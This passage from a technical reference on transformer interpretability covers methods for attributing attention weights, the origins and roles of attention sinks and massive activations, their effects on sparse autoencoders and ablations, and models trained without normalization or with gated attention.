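where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Suppose a head has queries and keys with two coordinates and rotates them by 30 degrees per token. If a query feature and a key feature both map to (1, 0), their product is 0.87 at a distance of one token, 0 at three tokens and −1 at six. The same two features can therefore attract attention nearby and repel it further away. Real heads rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds.

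In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found this kind of dependence in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing another. In one attention layer, a query piece and a key piece that were both active on almost every token interacted strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect.

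This also shows that one attention behaviour can be spread over several heads. An analyst who studies each head's feature pairs separately could mistake one learned mechanism for several unrelated ones.

### Following the weights through the softmax

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the competition directly. Its method, ACC++, explains one attention weight at a time. It needs only one forward pass, without patching or a trained replacement model.

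ACC++ first uses a singular value decomposition to split $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. In models with RoPE, it applies the rotation to the token vectors instead of the matrix, so each head still has a single $W_{QK}$. It then splits every earlier component's output along these directions and calculates what each piece adds to the scores of *all* positions.

To divide up the weight on a position $s$, ACC++ uses integrated gradients. It multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that grows from 0 to 1, and averages the gradient along the way. If a piece adds $c_j$ to the score of position $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is that position's weight at step $t$, the piece's share is

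$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\,\Big(c_s - \sum_j p_j(t)\,c_j\Big)\,dt$$

The bracket compares what the piece adds to the chosen position's score with what it adds on average across positions. It is zero for a piece that raises every score equally and positive for one that only lowers another position's score.

In the three-position example, the piece that added 2 to the second score gets a share of −0.34 in the first position's weight, and everything else together gets 0.26. Before rounding, these add up to −0.07, which is the actual weight of 0.26 minus the 0.33 the position would have if all scores were zero. The shares are additive, but they don't give the effect of removing a piece, since removing this one would raise the weight by 0.41, not 0.34.

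ACC++ therefore uses the shares only to decide what to remove first. It removes the pieces with the largest shares one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight drops below a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight the position would get if attention were uniform. The removed pieces become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the attention heads that wrote those pieces.

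Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ with their earlier method, ACC, which used a linear substitute for the softmax. On the indirect object task, ACC++ reduced the average circuit in Gemma 2 2B from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. In GPT-2 Small, it reduced the average circuit from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 nodes and 154 edges. The new circuits matched published reference circuits about as well as the old ones. The different treatment of the softmax can't explain all of the improvement, because ACC++ also defines its candidate pieces more narrowly.

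Removing or strengthening the selected pieces changed performance on the task much more than doing the same to random ones, even though the residual stream hardly changed. So the pieces affect the model's answers as well as the attention weights used to select them.

They are harder to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each piece from the texts where it was strongest, then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. It did for 63% of pieces in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is easy to pass, since even a vague description can do better than chance.

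The method did find that one of GPT-2 Small's name movers copies the correct name whether it comes first or second in the sentence, but locates it differently in each case. The head uses a feature automatically described as the second item in a parallel pair when the name comes second, and more general cues about repetition when it comes first. Freezing the attention patterns would probably hide this difference, because the graph could show the same head copying a name in both cases.

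ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a piece, so a circuit can end at an MLP partway through the model. It therefore complements transcoder graphs, which trace the MLPs but not the attention scores. The size of the circuit also depends on the threshold, which the researchers set by looking at the distribution of attention weights.

### Passing credit back through queries, keys and values

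*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces attention and MLP layers with one method, Unpack. Unpack treats both attention heads and MLPs as lookups that select stored values and add them up. Attention weights select the values in a head, and neuron activations select them in an MLP. Unpack starts from each component's contribution to a logit, divides this credit among the values that produced it, then divides it again among the earlier components that caused those values to be selected. It repeats this until all the credit reaches the input tokens. Like ACC++, it needs only one forward pass.

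The method depends heavily on which of a head's inputs receive credit. On 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues checked how often the correct name received more credit than any other token:

| Where a head's credit goes | How it is shared among tokens | Correct name ranked first | Ignoring the start token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | By attention weight | 2% | 38% |
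| Queries, keys and values | By attention weight | 64% | 99% |
| Queries, keys and values | By effect on the head's output | 97% | 98% |

The start token, which the researchers put before each sentence, often receives a lot of attention, but its value adds little to the output. In the heads that copy the name, the cosine similarity between a token's value and the head's output was only 0.08 for the start token, compared with 0.93 for the correct name. Attention weights alone are therefore a poor measure of a token's contribution, even when the analyst doesn't need to explain how the weights were computed.

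Ranking the correct name first is a fairly weak test, because any method that detects copying should do it. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured support for the wrong name, which appears twice in the sentence. Its first mention received 22% of the credit and its second only 7%. In control sentences without a repeated name, a name in the second position received 24% of the credit for predicting itself. This fits the published explanation of the task, in which the second mention triggers heads that suppress the repeated name. The first mention also received more credit than the second in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, although the size of the gap varied a lot.

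Unpack also recovered three known connections between types of heads in GPT-2 Small. For example, the heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among the influences on the name movers' queries. The expected heads appeared among the 100 strongest influences in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. But the researchers examined queries, keys and values separately and already knew which to check for each connection. Without that knowledge, components that lie on many routes can rank highly just because small credits add up.

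Chen and colleagues tested Unpack only on the indirect object task, which researchers already understand unusually well. Unpack's basic rule divides credit for a score according to what each component adds at the attended position, so it gives less direct information about competition than ACC++ does. Unpack also describes only what the model did on a prompt, so researchers still need interventions to show what would happen if a component were missing.

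Another option is to train a replacement for the attention layers, as transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) does this with many more heads than the original model has, but only a few are active at each token. Each head writes in a single direction, which makes its output easier to interpret. The heads still compute attention patterns, so an analyst has to explain how positions compete for attention.

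### The softmax at the output

The final softmax makes vocabulary tokens compete in the same way. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, its log-probability is

$$\ln p_t = z_t - \ln\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Raising one logit increases the softmax denominator and so lowers the probability of every other token. A component can therefore make "Paris" less likely by raising the logit for "Rome", without changing the logit for "Paris".

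When an analyst subtracts one token's log-probability from another's, the sum in the softmax denominator cancels because it is the same for both tokens. This leaves the difference between their logits, which is additive as long as the final normalization scale is fixed. For single logits, Chen and colleagues in effect subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, as *The Hydra Effect* does. This doesn't make log-probabilities additive, because the logarithm of the softmax sum isn't an average of the logits.

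Probabilities can be very misleading as a measure of importance. In the made-up model from the beginning of this reference, the logit for "Paris" is 6 higher than the logit for "Rome". Head A contributes 5 to this difference, the MLP contributes 3, and head B contributes −2. If these are the only two tokens, removing components has the following effects:

| Removed | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Change in probability (percentage points) |
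|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 99.8% | |
| Head A | 1 | 73.1% | −26.6 |
| MLP | 3 | 95.3% | −4.5 |
| Head A and the MLP | −2 | 11.9% | −87.8 |

The MLP matters 60% as much as head A when measured by logits, but seems to matter about a sixth as much when measured by probability. Removing both lowers the probability by almost three times the sum of the separate effects, because either one alone is enough to keep "Paris" ahead.

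A logit difference compares only two tokens, so it can miss an intervention's effect on the others. For example, the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" may not change even if the intervention makes "London" the most likely answer. Researchers who use logit differences to assign credit to model components should also check which token the model predicts after the intervention.

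## Attention sinks and massive activations

In most trained language models, many attention heads give a large share of their weight to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The residual stream at the same token usually contains a few enormous values, called massive activations. Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023 while looking for an efficient way to run models on very long texts. They kept only the most recent tokens in memory, and perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts. The problem went away when they also kept the first four tokens.

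*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu, 2024) counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

### Why a softmax invites a sink

A head's attention weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. An induction head, for example, has nothing to copy if the current token has not appeared before. If it spread its weight over ordinary tokens, it would add a meaningless average of their values to the residual stream. It can avoid this by putting the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

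*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes this out. Let the sink be at position 0, with a value vector of about zero, and let $\tilde A_{ij}$ be the weights the other tokens would have if the sink were absent. The head's output is then

$$\sum_j A_{ij}v_j \approx (1-A_{i0})\sum_{j\ge 1}\tilde A_{ij}v_j, \qquad 1-A_{i0}=\frac{\sum_{j\ge1}e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i0}}+\sum_{j\ge1}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

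The factor $1-A_{i0}$ acts as a gate on the whole head. If the sink has a score of 5 and three other tokens have scores of 0, the gate is 0.02 and the head adds almost nothing. If one of the other scores rises to 8, the gate opens to 0.95.

The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the first token's use as a sink to this asymmetry.

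### From a spike to a fixed key

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations produce sinks in Llama and Qwen models. The process usually starts in one or two early MLPs, such as the second layer's MLP in Llama 2 7B.

These MLPs multiply two branches together, one of which first goes through the SiLU function. For the tokens that develop spikes, SiLU hardly changes its input, so each output coordinate is approximately a quadratic function of the normalized input $h$. In the coordinates that spike, a single direction $s$ dominates this function:

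$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is a large constant that depends on the MLP's weights, and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$. The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda_k\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which seems to be a slip. A normalized input has length $\sqrt d$, so its projection on $s$ is $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, whose square is $d\cos^2\theta$.

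The square makes the MLP very selective. In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096, and the squared cosine between a random direction and $s$ averages about 1/4,096. An input that points exactly along $s$ therefore produces an output about 4,096 times larger than a random input. All the coordinates that spike share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

Because the first token attends only to itself, attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns almost any token towards $s$. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also spike, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and so go through nearly the same map.

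Later blocks write values to these coordinates that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike, so the residual stream carries the spike through most of the model. One or a few blocks near the end cancel it by writing values of similar magnitude and opposite sign.

In between, normalization makes different spike tokens almost identical. Suppose a vector of 4,096 entries has 2,000 and −1,000 in two coordinates and values of about 1 everywhere else. RMSNorm divides it by about 35, which leaves 57 and −29 in the two large coordinates and 0.03 in the rest. A token with spikes of 1,800 and −900 in the same coordinates gives nearly the same result, even if all its other coordinates are different. The key matrix then maps both tokens to nearly the same key. In heads whose queries tend to lie close to that key, these tokens become sinks. Anything else a component writes at the token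 with the 2,000 spike reaches the next block at about 1/35 of its original size.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similar process in Qwen3-4B. The spike appears in layer 7, where the learned weights of the norm before the MLP also help amplify the first token. Sinks emerge in the next layer. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the first token's norm and the attention it receives both rise sharply near layer 2.

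Timing alone doesn't establish that the spikes cause the sinks, but an intervention gives more direct evidence. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three massive coordinates of Llama 3 8B at ordinary values throughout the model. The first token's share of attention fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, while attention to the previous token hardly changed.

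### GPT-2's version of the circuit

The same intervention did not remove the sink from GPT-2 or Pythia 410M. The sink forms differently in GPT-2. Its queries include a learned bias $b_Q$, so each attention score contains the term $b_Q\cdot k_j$, which depends on the key at position $j$ but not on the query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that this term is much larger at the first position than elsewhere. The first MLP turns the first position's embedding into a vector with massive activations in the coordinates that affect this term most.

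They tested each part of the circuit in GPT-2 Small by changing it and measuring the average attention to the first token across all layers except the first three and the last.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 1.7% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 56.1% |
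| Set the key weights for three massive coordinates to zero | 36.7% |
| Set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 56.3% |

The sink therefore depends on the token's position, not its identity. Many models without query biases or without position embeddings still develop sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form through different circuits in different architectures.

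The 36.7% seems to conflict with Li's result, since the sink in GPT-2 kept all its attention when Li held three massive coordinates at ordinary values. The normalization scale may explain the difference. Setting key weights to zero leaves the massive activations in the residual stream, so LN still divides the rest of the first token's vector by a huge number. Li removed them from the stream, so LN would have divided by a much smaller number and enlarged the rest, perhaps by enough to preserve the sink. Li instead attributes the difference between models to their architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and applies rotary embeddings to whole queries and keys. It's hard to tell with only three models, which differ in many ways.

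### Training runs that separate spikes from sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time to find out which ones matter. They define the sink ratio as the share of heads that give more than 30% of their attention, on average, to some token in the first half of a 64-token text.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
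|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm, 32 heads of dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, with the input norm only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic tanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Ungated MLPs with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention layers instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Heads of dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
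| Heads of dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A gate on each head, the same for all inputs | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

The runs with different normalization show that a model can have sinks without massive activations. Sandwich norm limits how much a block can write to the stream. It cut the largest activation by 86% but left the sink ratio almost unchanged. Dynamic tanh applies a bounded curve to each coordinate separately, so a spike in one can't shrink the others. The model trained with it had more sinks than the baseline.

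Head size matters more for sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others. Smaller heads also reduce the model's total attention capacity, but that doesn't fully explain their lower sink ratio. With 512 heads of dimension 8, which have the same total capacity as the baseline's 32 larger heads, the ratio was still only 11.0%.

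Training choices can move attention sinks and massive activations in opposite directions. Removing weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. Training on twice as much text lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%. McClendon and colleagues also found that weight decay controls the scale of activations. When they continued training a small model from near its peak activation scale, the typical activation kept growing without weight decay and shrank with it.

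Baroni and colleagues found similar evidence in a version of GPT-2 Medium whose LNs were removed only after pretraining. In the original model, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, mostly because of an attention head rather than an MLP. In the LN-free version, it stays between about 300 and 500. But the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

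Their auxiliary loss encourages this change, but the first token also lost its unusual norm in runs without that loss. They suggest that the model adapts because a constant scale no longer corrects for differences in norm. They compared the sink rate with that of the original model, not a fine-tuned control, so the extra training may explain some of the ten-point drop.

### What sinks might be for

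The simplest explanation is that sinks are a default state for heads with no useful output to add. If so, a model with a better way to switch heads off shouldn't need sinks, and the gating runs support this. A gate computed from the current vector almost eliminated sinks without worsening perplexity. A gate that was the same for all inputs did not have this effect, presumably because it can't switch a head off for some tokens and on for others. A single input-dependent gate shared by all the heads left a sink ratio of 31.2%, as expected if heads need to be switched off separately.

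Induction heads also behave this way. Li found that three of GPT-2's induction heads gave 79% to 97% of their attention to the first token on ordinary text. On repeated sequences of random tokens, induction heads moved most of their attention to the token they should copy.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when each head was given a separate learned sink, the sink absorbed most of the unused weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. This fits less well with the idea that heads only need somewhere to put unused weight, since the learned sink should then have been enough. One possible reason is that this type of learned sink has the same score for every query, while the first token's score can vary with the query and so gives the head finer control.

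Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer mixes in information from other tokens, and after many layers the tokens could become too similar. Attending to a first token that contributes little would slow this down. The gating runs can't distinguish this explanation from the previous one, since a gate can also reduce mixing.

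Context length might distinguish between these explanations, because a brake on mixing should be more useful when there are more tokens to mix. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, although the largest activation grew tenfold to 38,470. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when the nearby words are enough to make a prediction. The fall in the sink ratio is only weak evidence against the brake explanation, because they measured it on 64-token texts, which are much shorter than any context from which these models had learned to predict.

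Li offers some evidence for the brake. Li treated each head's attention pattern as a matrix, applied it repeatedly, and measured how much a difference between positions could grow before it died away. In 86% of GPT-2's heads and 99.7% of Llama 3 8B's, the possible growth was smaller than when Li shuffled each token's attention weights among the positions it could attend to. Removing the sink from Llama raised the typical growth factor from 1.4 to 7.4.

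However, this calculation leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. Attention to the first token reduces the weight left for other tokens, so the damping follows almost directly from the attention pattern. The damping doesn't show that the model needs a sink to keep its tokens distinct.

The 2024 paper on massive activations makes a third proposal, that they serve as a bias the architecture lacks. According to McClendon and colleagues, it also found that massive activations do not form in models with explicit attention biases. Delisle and Tan provide a good test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layer of each model, massive activations cause the first principal component to account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along this component with the average over all tokens, or with the average at the same position in other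 texts.

| Model | Original loss | With the overall average | With the average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

In the first three models, the value along this direction behaves like a bias, since it carries almost no information about the text but the models depend on it. The positional average works less well in Pythia and Qwen, probably because other tokens also have massive activations, at positions that vary from text to text.

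Finally, massive activations could be a by-product of how models are built and trained. One version of this idea is that they protect the first token from very large gradients, since it collects gradients from all the tokens that attend to it. The Jacobian of LN contains a factor of $1/\sigma$, so a longer residual stream vector would reduce these gradients. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time in a 51-million-parameter model and found that the gradient was inversely proportional to the scale. This confirms that a long vector has the proposed effect, but doesn't show that the vector grows because of it.

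No particular coordinate seems special. Removing the largest one changed the scale by only about 5% in that model, and three copies of Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds shared none of their top three coordinates.

The gating results make the default-state account the most convincing one for sinks. Massive activations look like a convenient way for a pre-norm model to build sinks, but other designs perform equally well without them. Removing either from a trained model may still do harm. Shi and colleagues weakened the sinks in Qwen3-4B by masking some of the coordinates that attention reads. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on each of five benchmarks, but they advise against eliminating sinks.

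### Misleading attention maps and averages

Sinks make attention maps hard to interpret. On ordinary text, an inactive induction head looks much like any other inactive head, so an analyst who averages attention patterns over such text could miss its function, which shows up only on text that triggers it. The weight on the sink is also a poor guide to what the head copies. For example, the start token contributed little to GPT-2's name-copying heads.

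One remedy is to leave out the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to one. This makes the pattern easier to see but hides how active the head is, so an analyst should report the sink's weight separately. Even then, attention patterns aren't a reliable guide to which heads matter. None of the summaries of attention or weight matrices that Li tried predicted which heads would do the most damage when removed, in any of the three models.

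Massive activations also distort averages. If one token in 100 has a value of 3,000 in some coordinate and the others have 0, the average is 30, a value that no token has. Mean ablation would set the coordinate to 30 at every token. In Pythia 1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a cosine of 0.95 between the average activation vector and the first principal component, so the average mostly reflects that dominant direction.

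Leaving out the first token can fix this, but only in some models. The next table gives the share of middle-layer variance along the first principal component.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

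The two Llama rows show that whether it works can even depend on how the researcher prepares the text. A method tested only on GPT-2 could therefore fail on Qwen for a reason that did not arise on GPT-2.

### Sparse autoencoders and the dominant direction

A sparse autoencoder trained on all tokens has to reconstruct the massive activations, and it can do so in many ways. Suppose the dominant direction is the first of two coordinates and the vector is (8, 0). A single feature along (1, 0) can reconstruct it. Two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) reconstruct it equally well, since they add up to (8, 0) when each has strength 5. But deleting the first of these two features leaves (4, −3), so the second coordinate becomes −3 instead of 0.

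Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with different random seeds and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted each one. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. In the four models where they separated disturbance along the dominant direction from disturbance outside it, the disturbance outside it accounted for most or all of the rise in loss. Researchers often use such rankings to choose features for circuits, so they may be selecting features that depend on the random seed.

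The problem is fairly easy to reduce. Excluding the features that point partly along the dominant direction (at most 4% of the total) raised the share of top features with a match to between 77.5% and 96%. The top features in the new ranking were also somewhat better for changing the model's behaviour. On a task that required switching a verb between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia 1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 Small and 4% in Qwen2.5 7B.

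Researchers can also exclude the troublesome tokens when training autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, leaves out activations from tokens that mark the start or end of a text. Such autoencoders may fail on the excluded tokens. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders without unusually long activation vectors. On GPT-2 Small's ordinary tokens, these reconstructed the activations about as well as standard autoencoders did. But when the reconstructions replaced the model's activations at every token, the loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard autoencoder. An analyst who uses an autoencoder trained this way should keep the original activations at the excluded tokens, and the resulting circuit won't explain what happens there.

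*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) notes that even when an autoencoder selects features by comparing scores across a whole batch of tokens, long vectors can take up a disproportionate number of the available features, because they produce high scores whether or not the features match their direction.

Coordinates whose average is large across all tokens, not just at a few, cause another problem. Sparse autoencoder features that point against the average may never activate. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) measured the ratio of the average activation vector's length to the variation around it. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.89 with the share of features that were inactive at the start of training. GPT-2 has massive activations but almost no inactive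 features, so the two problems should be treated as distinct.

### Ablations that remove a hidden constant

If a trained model depends on a massive activation, deleting the component that writes it can damage the model on any task. When Delisle and Tan removed only the dominant direction from the output of the second-layer MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring the missing values in the middle layer hardly helped, since the layers in between had already run without them. Removing a random direction from the same output had no effect.

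An analyst who set this MLP's output to zero would probably conclude, correctly, that it was essential to whatever task they were studying, but would learn nothing about how the model performs the task. In GPT-2 Small, removing the dominant direction from either of two early MLPs made almost no difference, so an analyst used to that model would have no reason to expect this problem.

Removing massive activations can damage a model even when its attention sink survives. When Li held three massive coordinates at ordinary values, the loss rose from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1 in GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Llama 3 8B, although only Llama lost its sink. Doing the same to three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. In GPT-2 and Pythia, some of the harm may have come from the change in the normalization scale, which made the other coordinates at the first token much larger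 after normalization.

Activation patching between two similar prompts should largely avoid this problem, because the massive activations are nearly the same in both and the patch leaves them in place. If an analyst deletes a component, replacing its output with the average for that position is safer than using zero or an overall average, at least in models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, where the constant depends almost entirely on position. In Qwen2.5 7B, even the positional average raised the loss by 1.9, so an analyst would first have to find the other tokens that carry massive activations and treat them separately.

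## Models trained from the start without these parts

Researchers can also train a model without the troublesome parts, which avoids the question of whether an altered copy still works like its original. Several substitutes for LN and softmax perform about as well as the standard parts, but most replace one nonlinear step with another. Some designs made specifically for analysis go further, and they require anywhere from a few percent more training data to 1,000 times as much compute.

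### Dynamic tanh and its successors

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of LNs against their inputs in trained image and speech models. For a single token the points lie on a straight line, because LN divides all its coordinates by the same number. Tokens with larger values have flatter lines, and in deeper layers the lines together form an S-shaped curve much like the tanh function. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced each normalization with dynamic tanh (DyT):

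$$\text{DyT}(x)=\tanh(\alpha x)\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Each DyT layer learns a single number $\alpha$, which determines how large a value must be before the curve flattens it. Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, had a final training loss at most 0.01 higher with DyT than with RMSNorm. The language models needed more tuning than the image models, mainly of the starting value of $\alpha$.

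Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better curve than DyT's and chose the error function, which has a similar S shape. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.94 with the error function, 2.94 with LN and 2.97 with DyT.

*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and proposes a related curve that treats extreme values more as normalization does. The idea is easiest to see by separating one coordinate from the rest:

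$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\frac{\sqrt d\,x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}x_j^2}}\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt d\,x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+C}}$$

Replacing the sum over the other coordinates with a constant $C$ gives an S-shaped function of $x_i$ alone. In the search by Chen, Lu and colleagues, a function of this form matched LN on image classification but did slightly worse than tanh, so imitating normalization more closely doesn't necessarily make a better model.

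DyT removes one obstacle to circuit analysis and adds another. A component that writes only to the second coordinate can no longer change the first, as component B did in the earlier two-dimensional example. But the effects of components that write to the same coordinate don't add, because tanh is nonlinear. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and two components each write 1 to a coordinate. The output is tanh(2), or 0.96. Removing either component lowers it by 0.20, to tanh(1), or 0.76, although an even split would credit each with 0.48.

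DyT also changes a vector's direction, which LN's division does not. It leaves (0.3, 0.1) almost unchanged but turns (3, 1) into roughly (1.00, 0.76). A feature's direction after DyT therefore depends on its strength and on what else is in the stream. An analyst could record the ratio of output to input and hold it fixed, as RelP does for activation functions, but would need a separate ratio for every coordinate instead of one scale per token.

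These problems may be mild in practice. In the layer normalization layers that Zhu and colleagues plotted, about 99% of values fell in the nearly straight middle of the curve. If the same holds in trained DyT models, DyT is close to a fixed linear map for most coordinates and limits only the extreme ones. Nobody seems to have measured the error of direct logit attribution in such a model.

*SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely autoencoder features interact in toy language models, uses DyT because it makes the Jacobian of the whole MLP block manageable. DyT acts on each coordinate separately, so its Jacobian is diagonal, whereas LN's Jacobian has an entry for every pair of coordinates.

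### Training without a squashing function

A fixed linear map would be easier to analyze than any of these curves. Zhu and colleagues tried one in a vision transformer, which classifies images by treating patches as tokens, by dropping the tanh and keeping $\alpha$. The model reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged. Chen, Lu and colleagues also failed to train a vision transformer with an unbounded linear function, but clipping the function at −1 and 1 was enough to match LN's accuracy of 82.3%. Training these models evidently requires something that limits extreme values, and clipping works nearly as well as a smooth curve.

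Constraints on the weights can provide that limit instead. Zhu and colleagues compared DyT with σReparam, which controls how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and with Fixup and SkipInit, which rely on carefully chosen starting weights. They tuned the learning rate for each method.

| Method | Nonlinear step in place of LN | Accuracy, base size | Accuracy, large size |
|---|---|---|---|
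| LN | Division by the scale | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| DyT | Tanh of each coordinate | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| σReparam | None | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Fixup | None | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| SkipInit | None | 74.1% | 75.6% |

DyT has the best accuracy, but σReparam looks more useful for circuit analysis because it performs about as well as LN and leaves only fixed weight matrices after training. This comparison covered only image models, so the loss in performance could be larger for language models.

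Small language models can be trained without normalization. Nabeshima's *TinyModel* (2024) has four layers, 44 million parameters and ReLU activations, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Nabeshima built it for interpretability research and released it with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Every block reads the residual stream directly, so no component can affect another by changing a normalization scale, and direct logit attribution is exact. The attention and activation functions are still nonlinear. A four-layer model trained on very simple text is also an easy case, since the residual stream has few layers over which to grow.

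### Gates on attention heads

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, let attention heads switch off without a sink, by adding a gate after the weighted sum of values. A learned matrix and a sigmoid turn the normalized vector at the current position into numbers $g_i$ between 0 and 1, which multiply the head's result:

$$\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,x_jW_V\,\text{diag}(g_i)\,W_O$$

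They compared more than 30 variants, mostly in a mixture-of-experts model that used 2.5 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token. The table shows results after 400 billion training tokens.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to the first token | Average of each layer's largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One number per coordinate of each head | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
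| One number per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Applied to the values before the sum | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same for all inputs | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The restricted gate improves perplexity but leaves the sink almost intact, presumably because it can't switch a head off. Gating the values reduces massive activations much more than it reduces sinks, which supports the later evidence that the two can occur separately. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, since adding query heads with as many parameters as the largest gate lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and the gate for whole heads added just 1.6 million parameters.

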